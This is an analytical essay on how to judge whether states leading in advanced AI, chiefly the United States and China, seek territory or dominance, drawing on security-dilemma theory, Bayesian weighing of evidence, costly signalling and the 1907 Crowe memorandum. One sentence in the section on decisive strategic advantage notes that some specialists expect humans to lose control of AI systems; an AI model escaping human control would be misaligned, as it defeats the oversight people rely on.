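# Judging whether states that lead in advanced AI seek territory or dominance

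## What counts as territorial or hegemonic ambition, and why advanced AI raises the question

Territorial ambition is a state's desire to govern land and people that it does not govern now. Hegemonic ambition is a state's desire to set the rules that other states follow, in a region or worldwide, whether or not it governs their territory. Governments have long tried to detect both in their rivals, because this helps them predict whether a concession will calm a rival or encourage it. Competition over advanced AI has revived the question. Advanced AI here means systems at or near the frontier of capability, and the more powerful ones that developers expect to build next. The United States and China lead that competition, and people in each country suspect the other of wanting more than security and commercial gain.

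When scholars of international relations say that a state "wants" something, they mean that the people who make its policy want it. Those people disagree with one another and leave office, so a judgment about a state's aims can go out of date.

### What a state may be after

Territory is the easiest object of ambition to recognise. Russia, for example, claimed a new border when it annexed Crimea in 2014. A state can also seek control over resources that others need, such as ore, oil or chip factories, without changing any borders. A government does this when it threatens a weaker neighbour into signing over exclusive rights to its cobalt mines. A third object is influence over institutions, the bodies and rules through which states settle their common business. A government seeks such influence when it founds a development bank so that it can write the lending conditions. The widest object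 is general dominance, the ability to prevail over other states on any question. Napoleon's France, which tried to arrange the affairs of a whole continent, is a standard example.

Security and market share are different aims, though the behaviour can look similar. Poland ordered hundreds of tanks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most likely to keep Russian forces out. South Korea supports its memory-chip makers to help them outsell their competitors. Market share differs from control of a resource because customers are free to leave. A buyer who dislikes a Korean supplier's terms can look for another seller, but may not find one at a chokepoint (a stage in a supply chain that few suppliers control). A large enough market share can become a chokepoint even if nobody planned it.

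One act can serve several of these aims, so the act alone doesn't show which of them a government has. Suppose a government helps a national company build data centres in a poorer country. It may want the revenue or a safe place for backup computing. It may also want some control over the host's communications, or the host's vote in an international body.

### Why a state may be after it

Knowing the object does not settle the motive. A frightened government may seize a strip of land as a buffer, and a frightened government may even seek dominance, on the theory that only the strongest state is safe. Three terms separate the motives:

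- A **security seeker** arms, allies or competes because it fears others, and would stop if it felt safe.
- An **expansionist state** wants more territory or control over others even when it is already secure. Some scholars write "greedy state" for the same thing.
- An **opportunistic state** would like more power or territory but acts only when the cost looks low.

In 1994 the political scientist Randall Schweller drew a related contrast between "wolves" and "jackals", which *Whose Revisionism, Which International Order* (Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont, 2023) examines. Wolves pursue expansion recklessly because fear of loss does not deter them; Schweller counted Napoleon and Hitler among them. Jackals want the same things but dislike risk, so they wait for a wolf to move and then join in. The opportunistic state is a somewhat broader category, because it includes a state that acts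 alone once it has less to lose by expanding.

Opportunistic states are the hardest type to identify. As long as their neighbours are strong and alert, they may act exactly as contented states do. Observers can tell the two apart only once aggression becomes easier or less risky, which is late to be making that judgment.

### The security dilemma

A state that seeks only security can easily look expansionist. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and look aggressive to them. For a simple AI example involving chips, suppose that two states, A and B, both want only to be safe.

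1. State A makes the processors on which developers train advanced AI. It fears that B's armed forces will use them, and it restricts their sale.
2. B's leaders cannot inspect A's motive. They see a rival withholding something their whole economy needs, and they conclude that A means to contain B and keep it weak.
3. B pays for chip factories of its own, stockpiles what it can still buy and speeds up its AI programme.
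4. A's leaders see the build-up. They believe their own restriction was defensive, so they do not read B's programme as a response to it. They take it as evidence that B wanted supremacy all along, and they tighten the restriction.

Both states end up less safe, and each now has evidence against the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account of this dilemma. Van Jackson, discussing Jervis on the blog Duck of Minerva, stresses that the dilemma exists only if neither side wants to overturn existing arrangements, a condition people often forget. If A does want to dominate B, B has interpreted the restriction correctly and their aims conflict. Reassurance helps when neither state seeks dominance, but it may be dangerous when one does. Leaders have to choose a policy without knowing which situation they are in.

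The conditions for the dilemma exist between the United States and China. US-led restrictions have blocked China from buying some of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026), and China's leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. The dilemma would produce this sequence, but the same sequence would also occur if China had wanted its own chip industry for other reasons, or if Washington had aimed to contain China from the start.

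*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that observers can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore honestly disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that China is now racing the United States to build AI far beyond human ability, but they warn that China may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing the competition as a race.

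### Changing the balance and changing the rules

Scholars also distinguish revisionist states, which want to change the existing distribution of power or the rules of international order, from status quo states, which are content with both. Arnold Wolfers, who introduced the distinction in 1962, used "revisionist" for countries prepared to change the established order by force if necessary, and he assumed that such countries would seek superiority over others. Schweller later put states on a single scale, from those that would make any sacrifice to keep existing arrangements to those that would make any sacrifice to overturn them. A state in the middle would make no sacrifice for either.

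In *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019) argue that the single scale measures how dissatisfied a state is but not what it is dissatisfied with. A state that wants more military power to defend the existing rules has no sensible place on it. They instead ask whether a state wants to change the distribution of military power, and whether it wants to change the rest of the international order, which includes rules, institutions and the way territory, alliances and prestige are shared out. The answers give four types of state.

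| | Accepts the order | Wants to change the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the military balance** | Status quo | Reformist |
| **Wants to change the military balance** | Positionalist | Revolutionary |

Real states fall somewhere between these pure types. A *status quo* state likes both the balance and the order, but it may still fight hard to stop others from changing either.

A *positionalist* state accepts the rules and wants a better military position under them. Many security seekers are positionalist, such as a regional power that feels outgunned and arms to close the gap with its neighbour. Conquest can also be positionalist when rulers regard it as legitimate. States have generally treated annexation as illegitimate since the Second World War, so a forcible annexation in 2014 is evidence that the state opposes the order itself, whereas one in the sixteenth century might not have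 been.

A *reformist* state is satisfied with the military balance but wants different rules. The term does not imply praise, since such a state may be acting for a domestic industry or ideology. It may want rules that protect its current military advantage or, if it is weak, rules that restrain stronger states.

A *revolutionary* state wants to change both, and states can come to want this for different reasons. In one account, Russia felt threatened, wanted a safer military position, and came to see the Western-led order as the obstacle. In a rival account, Russia wanted status, which it could not get while the United States stayed on top. The two accounts describe similar conduct today but differ on what might have prevented it.

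The older theories had trouble explaining revisionism by dominant powers, because they assumed that the leading state had written the rules and profited from them. Asking separately about the military balance and the international order removes this difficulty, since a leading state can be satisfied with the balance and still want to rewrite the order. Cooley and his co-authors suspect that this describes the United States under George W. Bush, whose administration embraced preventive war and invaded Iraq in 2003, and under Donald Trump, who rejected much of the existing system of trade and alliances. The distinction also helps explain why European allies opposed the Iraq war through diplomacy and did not arm against Washington. They objected to the change in the rules, but their own place in the military balance was not under threat.

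Jackson goes much further and argues that a hegemon is the foremost revisionist, since it imposes new orders and expects others to join them. A reader replied under the post that the word "revisionist" loses some of its use if every hegemon is revisionist by definition. That seems right, because a test that the leading state automatically fails gives no information about that state. The older assumption that the leading state must be a status quo power had the same problem.

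Kustermans and colleagues point out that, whatever typology is used, someone still has to decide what the existing order is. Chinese policy looks more revisionist when judged against a liberal order, with its expectations about rights and open markets, than against an order that requires sovereign states only to coexist. They add that the pursuit of power is not revisionist in itself, because no general rule forbids a state to grow richer or to spend heavily on its army. By the same reasoning, a government that tries to build the world's best AI systems breaks no accepted rule, and an observer who calls the effort revisionist needs evidence about what the systems are for.

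### What a large lead in AI could change

A state may behave moderately because its leaders want no more than they have, or because rivals would retaliate, allies would desert it, or a war would do it too much harm. In ordinary times, observers often don't need to know which reason applies, because these outside limits hold whatever the leaders want. A very large lead in AI might remove the limits. A record of good behavior would then be weaker evidence of the leaders' aims than it seems, because it dates from a time when others could still punish misconduct.

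In the extreme case, a state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers expect this to happen. In this account, AI systems take over the work of AI research, and progress accelerates until a small lead becomes too large for anyone to close. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons and defences, such as missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Specialists dispute almost every step. Some expect countermeasures or espionage to cancel such a lead, and others expect humans to lose control of the systems before any state could benefit from them.

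The idea that AI could give one state a decisive advantage affects conduct even if it is wrong, because leaders act on what they believe a rival might achieve. It can also lead states to seek the same advantage out of greed or fear. An expansionist state would want it for what it could then take, while a security seeker might want it so that no other state could have it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay Amadori and colleagues cite at length, proposed that the United States should win the AI race clearly and then offer China a deal. Washington would leave Beijing's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and China would accept limits on its AI. Aschenbrenner presented this as a route to safety, but it also fits the definition of hegemony because one state would be setting rules for the others, and an official in Beijing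 would very likely notice that.

Cooley and his co-authors observe that a rising state usually has good reason to wait, since the balance of power is already shifting in its favor, while a declining state has more reason to gamble. If leaders come to believe that the first state to cross some AI threshold will stay ahead permanently, neither kind of state will think it safe to wait. Analysts could then infer less about a state's deeper aims from a sudden national AI effort than they could from a sudden arms build-up in the past. They therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that a state with other aims would find too burdensome. They weigh each act by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the act if the state has one aim divided by its probability if the state has another.

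### Who leads, and by how much

The United States leads in advanced AI and China is second. Most measurements from 2026 put the gap at six to nine months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December.

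The order can shift within weeks. In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding comparisons and prompted the news site Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month. ABC News reported that by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies. Even in July, the model was well behind the best models at hacking, a skill with military uses. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

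*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a much smaller performance gap of around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. That need not contradict the American estimates, because the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's own results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of school competition mathematics problems, against 99.5 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a test of building software exploits, the scores were 21.4 and 57.2. Models all score near the top on easy tests, so an average that includes many of these tests will make the gap look small.

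It is less clear whether China is catching up. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported in September that Chinese companies were gaining ground using less computing power by being more efficient, though US agencies accused six of them of training on American models. Two months later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on such training. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares the number of companies instead, with three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers. Taiwan has no frontier model in these comparisons, but it matters to the contest because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

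Whether a lead of this size gives a decisive advantage is disputed. Aschenbrenner thought a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. If progress stays gradual, the same few months are a commercial edge that a competitor's next release may erase, as happened to Kimi K3.

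## Choosing signs that separate ambition from fear and from commerce

Observers have to work out what a government wants its lead in AI for, whatever the size of that lead. Almost everything a state does with AI fits several aims, so collecting more evidence does not help much at first. Analysts therefore begin by listing the explanations that could be true, then look for facts that would be common under one explanation and rare under another.

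Five explanations cover most cases: expansion, opportunism, security, commerce and domestic politics. Under the commercial explanation, the government mainly wants revenue, jobs and market share. Under the domestic one, a policy serves a leader, a ministry or an armed service in a contest at home and has little to do with foreign aims. Most governments act on several of these motives at once, so to compare the explanations, an analyst treats each as a claim about the main reason for a policy, which means only one can be true.

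### A table of rival explanations

Intelligence analysts have a standard table for this comparison. Richards Heuer, whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts, named the method analysis of competing hypotheses. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* he complains that most analysts pick the answer they find likeliest, check that the evidence fits it, and stop. They usually find plenty that fits, and they don't notice that most of it would fit other answers too. His method has eight steps:

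1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything that should have happened by now but hasn't.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and delete evidence that fits all of them equally.
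5. Go down each column and try to disprove the explanation at the top.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the ones you think are probably false.
8. Write down which future events would change your mind.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important, because people naturally take one explanation and look for evidence to support it. Working across the rows shows which evidence helps separate the explanations. He compares evidence that doesn't to a fever, which is a sign of illness but gives a doctor little help in deciding which illness a patient has. He also gives an invented example about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements were no help, because he might have said the same things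 whether or not he planned to retaliate. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were useful evidence, since Iraq would be more likely to send them if it was preparing to strike.

One of the explanations should usually be that the other government is hiding something. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer points out that they would also have seen no indication if the government was concealing its preparations. Before writing "there is no evidence", an analyst should therefore ask whether the evidence would be visible if the claim were true. For AI it often won't be, because much of the work takes place on computers that foreigners cannot inspect.

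Heuer lets analysts replace the pluses and minuses with numbers. Each cell then holds the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation at the top of the column is true. The table below uses invented numbers for an imaginary state.

| | Expansion | Opportunism | Security | Commerce | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting probability** | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Officials declare peaceful aims | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
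| Military AI spending rises | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The government officially demands foreign territory | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The peaceful declaration has the same probability in every column, so the analyst can delete that row. Rising military spending counts a little against commerce, because a government that mainly wants sales has less reason to buy weapons, but it can't separate expansion from security, because frightened governments arm as readily as ambitious ones. The territorial demand does separate those two, although it is still possible under the other explanations. A frightened state may want a buffer, and a leader in trouble at home may revive an old claim to please nationalists.

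### Turning a sign into a change in probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The two cases in the likelihood ratio are that the claim is true and that it is false.

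If we start from a 20 percent chance that the imaginary state from earlier is expansionist, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

- **Rising military AI spending** has a probability of 0.9 if the state is expansionist and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the odds rise to about 0.28. That is a probability of about 22 percent.
- **An official demand for foreign territory** has a probability of 0.5 if the state is expansionist and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 2.5. That is a probability of about 71 percent.

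Each calculation starts from the same 20 percent. Using several signs together is harder, because they may have a common cause.

The figures for a state that is not expansionist are averages of the other four columns of the table, weighted by their starting probabilities. For the territorial demand, the figure is (20 × 0.08 + 30 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.16) / 80 = 0.05. The result therefore depends on which rival explanations the analyst includes. Leaving out domestic politics, with the other proportions unchanged, would raise the probability of expansion after the demand from 71 percent to 81. The demand also cuts the probability of the security explanation from 30 percent to about 4, but leaves domestic politics close to where it began, at 11. The next sign to look for is one that separates expansion from domestic politics, such as whether the government keeps pressing the demand after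 an election.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, and the result depends heavily on the smaller one. The 71 percent falls to 56 if states that are not expansionist make such demands 10 percent of the time, and rises to 86 if they do so only 2 percent of the time. The probabilities assigned to military AI spending matter much less, because no plausible pair would make such spending a strong sign of expansion.

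The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the imaginary state makes no territorial demand, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.95 and the chance of expansion drops from 20 percent to about 12. Suppose instead that states are more guarded, so that only 10 percent of expansionists and 1 percent of the others would make the demand openly. An open demand would still raise the chance to 71 percent, but silence would lower it only to about 19. Concealment can therefore make silence almost useless as evidence without weakening the evidence from an open demand.

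Heuer's scoring is cruder than this. He first ranks the explanations by how many minuses each has, and gives the pluses far less weight. That works when a single fact can rule an explanation out, but hardly anything a state does is impossible under any of the five explanations here. Heuer advises the analyst to go back and judge how strong each minus is. Until then, a minus counts the same whether the evidence is half as likely under that explanation or 50 times less likely.

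The method has also done poorly in a test. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with a known statistical answer. The analysts taught the method did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Analysts taught the method were also less likely than the others to use the base rates, the starting probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. It is still worth listing the rival hypotheses and comparing them across each row, because a likelihood ratio requires both, but it is not worth counting the minuses.

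### Costly signals and cheap talk

The peaceful declaration was useless because any government can issue one. Scholars call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whatever the speaker wants. Costly signals are more informative, and *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send them. A leader can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks a commitment. A public promise ties hands if voters would punish the leader for backing down.

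In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Real leaders sometimes do, and Fearon treats this as a puzzle for the theory. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) partly explains why. Mobilisation both sinks costs, because the state pays for it whatever happens, and ties hands, because it improves the state's chances in a war. In a model that includes both effects, leaders can bluff. An expensive move is therefore good evidence of resolve but not proof.

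Fearon and Slantchev were mainly interested in how a state shows that it will fight. Judging ambition more often involves the opposite problem, reassurance, in which a state tries to show that it has no hostile aims. Andrew Kydd modelled this in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and Charles Glaser gave it a large role in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010). Both argue that a security seeker can sometimes identify itself by an act of restraint that an expansionist state would not copy. Such an act separates the two types when it meets two conditions:

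- The security seeker gains more from the act than the act costs it.
- The expansionist state gains less from the act than the act costs it.

Suppose that rivals offer to stop restricting chip sales to a state if it lets foreign inspectors into its largest AI computing centres. Ending the restrictions is worth 10 units to the state, whatever its aims. If it allowed inspection, a security seeker would lose 4 units from leaked commercial secrets. An expansionist state would lose 14, because it would also lose the surprise on which its plans depend. The security seeker would gain 6 units overall and accepts, while the expansionist would lose 4 overall and refuses, so observers can tell them apart by their answers.

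Small changes to the numbers spoil this result. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why such changes are common in practice. One reason is that power shifts, and a rising expansionist state gains a great deal by staying on good terms with stronger rivals until it has overtaken them. If open chip sales are worth 20 units to such a state, it too will accept the inspectors, and observers will learn nothing from its acceptance. Yoder thinks this is why Americans found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. China had shown no significant revisionism, but even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated then, because cooperation kept its economy growing and prevented containment.

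Yoder adds that observers usually know more about a declining state, because it probably revealed its preferences at the peak of its power, when little held it back. By that reasoning, Chinese analysts can learn more from American conduct in the 1990s and 2000s than American analysts can from Chinese conduct in the same years.

Restraint can also be too risky for peaceful states. If inspectors might expose weaknesses that an enemy could attack, the security seeker may lose 12 units instead of 4, and it will then refuse, just as the expansionist does. Yoder finds this problem in most of the reassuring acts that scholars have proposed, such as cutting forces, passing up easy conquests, signing arms control agreements and buying only defensive weapons, all of which can leave a peaceful state more exposed. Helping to maintain international rules is also a burden, and a state may leave that work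 to a stronger one even if it likes the rules. In the late nineteenth century, British leaders could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States rejected Britain's liberal trading order or was just benefiting from it without helping to maintain it.

Another difficulty is that an act may concern an issue the observer doesn't care about. China's push for control in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States has good reason to worry about the shipping lanes but little to worry about China's attachment to the islands. A state with wide ambitions will claim the narrow motive, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

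States that are already bargaining over something have an incentive to exaggerate what they want, so that they end up with the part they care about. A demand for territory can therefore be an opening bid, which is one reason to assign a probability above zero to such demands from states that are not expansionist. An observer who takes every large demand at face value will judge too many states to be expansionist.

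Cheap talk can carry information in some of these situations. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* explains that a threat may damage relations between two states even on matters unrelated to the dispute, so a government that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make one. Yoder describes another mechanism, from a model of Trager's in which two states bargain over two issues. A government that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of winning concessions there, which makes its claim about the other issue believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more convincing. If an AI power openly treated one dispute as minor, its claims about another might become more believable in the same way.

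Observers can make signals more informative. Yoder mentions a policy of limited containment that stays in place whatever the rising state does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be peaceful, because it faces some opposition either way. But a frightened state faces the same opposition and may arm against it. A declining state can instead withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does there. That gives better information, but the people in the region bear most of the risk.

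All of this assumes that observers interpret the signal correctly. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) shows that people tend to accept signals that fit their existing beliefs and dismiss those that don't.

### What a state says, builds and does

Outsiders rarely get to design a test like the inspection offer, so they have to rely on public evidence. In the Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, considers how much such evidence can show. He sorts it into what a state says, what it builds and what it does.

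Official statements can reveal priorities and timetables, but they are often vague. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would have "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. That could mean modern equipment, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or the ability to operate all over the world. Wuthnow suspects the leaders themselves may not have decided. Statements also have other purposes. A sentence about defeating Taiwanese independence may be there to deter Taiwan, to satisfy nationalists at home, or both. Statements also go out of date. Hardly anyone in 1975 could have predicted China's goals of 1985, because Deng Xiaoping's reforms came in between. Articles by Chinese academics and think-tank experts can help to interpret official policy, but foreigners struggle to tell which writers are well informed and which just publish a lot.

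What a state builds is harder to fake. Researchers have used satellite images to follow China's construction of islands in the South China Sea, and procurement documents to work out the structure of its military space and cyber force. But strategy explains only some of what states build. Wuthnow asks why China needs several aircraft carriers when the wars it mainly prepares for would be fought within range of its air bases. One reason may be that its navy wants a larger share of the budget. The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, can serve a plan for influence in Eurasia, but it also keeps construction workers employed and uses spare industrial capacity. National AI programmes are hard to interpret for the same reason, since ministries and companies benefit from them whatever the national strategy is. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because a government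 may be hiding either strengths or weaknesses. Even a state that has the means to attack may decide not to.

Conduct, such as seizing something, seems to be more direct evidence of ambition than writing. Yet Wuthnow warns that some aggressive incidents are not policy. A badly trained or reckless pilot can cause a dangerous encounter without orders from Beijing, although that explanation becomes less plausible if such encounters continue. Other acts are reactions, as when China punished South Korean businesses in 2017 because Seoul was considering an American missile defence system. The island-building looks much more like a deliberate plan, even though China called it defensive.

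Restraint is evidence too. Chinese forces could quickly have removed the Philippine marines from Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, but had not done so when Wuthnow wrote in 2019. In 2017 China stopped building a road in territory claimed by Bhutan after Indian troops intervened. Wuthnow reads this as a tactical withdrawal, made because China wanted India's goodwill on other matters. Either a contented state or an opportunistic one that expected the road to do it more harm than good would have stopped, so the episode is mainly evidence against the reckless kind of expansion.

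Each kind of evidence can correct another. Xi said in 2015 that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands, but satellite images soon showed that it had. Physical evidence can also be less alarming than a state's words. China often alluded to using force against Taiwan, but in 2019 its shipyards did not appear to be preparing for a major landing. An analyst then had reason to think an invasion was not close, though shipbuilding plans can change within a few years.

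Wuthnow recommends that analysts look for innocent explanations, learn how the government makes its decisions, and take contrary evidence seriously. Most encounters between Chinese and American forces are safe and professional, but these rarely make the news, so someone who relies only on headlines will overestimate how often China behaves dangerously. The same cautions apply to evidence about Washington. American strategy documents are partly appeals to Congress and to allies, and American armed services compete for budgets too.

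### Whether anyone can know a great power's intentions

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that even careful work of this kind cannot justify trust. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, by which he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know such plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them. His 2015 policy brief for the journal International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, applies the argument to the two countries. Rosato gives openness much less credit than Wuthnow, who had supposed that Chinese observers could read American intentions much more precisely than Americans could read China's.

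He then rejects the usual indirect clues:

- **Goals.** Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Even a known goal would not settle the matter, because a security seeker may plan to make itself safe by eliminating its rivals.
- **Ideology and democracy.** States have often fought others that shared their ideology. Democratic leaders can use their authority and their privileged information to get the wars they want.
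- **Arms.** Great powers rarely disarm much, since doing so is dangerous. They also need a mixture of weapons, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive.
- **Institutions.** Bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations cannot force powerful members to obey the rules, so membership shows little.
- **Past conduct.** It is informative only if the leader, the goals and the circumstances are all still the same.
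- **Declarations.** Aggressive states pretend to be peaceful, and peaceful states may pretend to be aggressive in order to deter attack.

Even a correct judgment of a state's current plans would leave its future plans unknown. Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the case to periods that other scholars regard as examples of trust, including the improvement in relations between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. He argues that in each period the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. In the chapter *Against Optimism*, he also rejects the idea that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one.

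In *Correspondence* (2015), Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen disputed Rosato's article. All four had previously defended some kind of evidence that Rosato dismisses. Glaser and Kydd had argued that restraint is informative when an expansionist state would have to give up too much to show it. Haas had argued that leaders see more threat in governments whose ideologies are far from their own, and Owen had argued that liberal democracies can recognise one another as peaceful.

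Some of Rosato's criticisms hold up well against these positions. Weapons are often hard to sort into offensive and defensive, and AI makes this harder, because a system that finds flaws in software can be used to repair or exploit them. Yoder reports that Kydd and Glaser acknowledge that a purely defensive force can leave a peaceful state worse off. Rosato's case against ideology is less convincing. His main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought Britain, France, Italy and the United States. The example works only if the Kaiser's Germany was also a liberal power. Many historians would say it wasn't, in which case the war doesn't count against Owen's argument.

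The larger problem is that Rosato sets the standard at confidence, when a sign can be useful without making anyone sure. He shows that a great power can hardly ever be sure that another is peaceful, and neither the replies nor the signalling models give good reason to doubt that. But evidence about aims would be worthless only if every sign, even an official demand for a neighbour's land, were equally likely whatever a state wanted. Rosato does not claim this, and he allows that signs may reduce uncertainty slightly. Observers can also partly check his own condition for learning from past conduct, since they know whether the same leader is still in office.

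Changes in probability matter even when they fall short of certainty, because governments have to act anyway. In the illustration above, the analyst's estimate that the state is expansionist rises from 20 to 71 percent. That leaves a 29 percent chance that it is not, but a government might sensibly sell the state advanced chips at 20 percent and refuse at 71. Always assuming the worst would mean treating states that seek only security as enemies, which may frighten them into arming.

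Rosato predicted in 2015 that the United States and China would compete intensely if China's rise continued, because neither could be sure of the other's intentions. They now do, but this supports his theory less than it seems to, because they would also compete if either wanted dominance.

His pessimism is most justified about evidence that a state is peaceful. Yoder thinks reassurance is possible, but concludes that a state can usually show resolve more easily than peaceful aims. Friendly behaviour by a rising state has a likelihood ratio close to one, because a patient expansionist would behave the same way. An analyst who weighs evidence correctly may therefore learn quickly that a state is dangerous, but only slowly, if at all, that it is not.

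## What earlier expansionist and dominant powers did beforehand

The probabilities in the table of rival explanations were invented. We can get rough replacements from history by looking at what states did before they expanded and how often other states did the same. Only evidence that outsiders could have had at the time counts. Historians have since read many of the secret papers, but an analyst judging a government today rarely can.

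### Germany before 1914

On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk in the British Foreign Office, finished a long memorandum on relations with France and Germany. Germany had decided ten years earlier to build a battle fleet, and in 1905 it had provoked a crisis over French influence in Morocco. Crowe thought two hypotheses could explain the record:

- **A deliberate bid.** Germany was aiming at "a general political hegemony and maritime ascendency", which would eventually threaten Britain's existence.
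- **Unplanned assertion.** Germany had no such plan. It was promoting its trade, culture and interests wherever a peaceful opportunity appeared, and it left any larger role to an uncertain future.

Crowe saw a flaw in the idea that Germany was deliberately planning to destroy British power. A government with such a plan would have kept Britain friendly until its own forces were ready, yet Germany had picked one quarrel after another since 1884. Such quarrels count against a patient plan to expand, but a state that picks them may still want to expand.

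Crowe was less consistent about the fleet. He wrote that a bid for hegemony was perhaps the only quite consistent explanation for Germany's persistence in building it. A few pages later, he wrote that Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford under either hypothesis. If the later remark is right, the fleet was about equally likely under both hypotheses, and he should not have counted it as evidence.

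Crowe concluded that Britain did not have to decide whether Germany was deliberately seeking dominance or expanding without a plan. Unplanned expansion could turn into a deliberate bid at any stage, and German dominance would be just as dangerous if it came about without a plan. He therefore advised Britain not to interfere with Germany's peaceful trade or its shipbuilding, but to lay down two ships for every German one. He also wanted Britain to stop making concessions without getting anything in return, comparing Germany to a blackmailer whom payment only encourages. He pointed out that France had become easier to deal with after Britain faced it down at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898.

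A single policy suits both hypotheses because in both, Germany keeps growing until something stops it. Crowe wrote that the two seemed to exhaust the possibilities, but he left out fear. If German leaders were arming because they feared France and Russia, British firmness, combined with British agreements with both countries, would make them more afraid. Crowe's policy might still have been the best available, but his claim that the motive made no difference would no longer hold.

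Thomas Sanderson, who had retired the year before as the Foreign Office's most senior official, supplied the missing explanation in comments that February. The German Empire was only 35 years old, he wrote, and constantly insecure because it had a powerful and discontented neighbour on each side. He also reviewed Crowe's incidents. In Zanzibar, Germany had taken land that Britain and France had promised each other to respect, but Germany had made no such promise. During the Boer War, the Germans protested rudely when Britain stopped their ships, but the British had seized three German mail steamers almost at once and found nothing to justify the seizures on the two they searched thoroughly.

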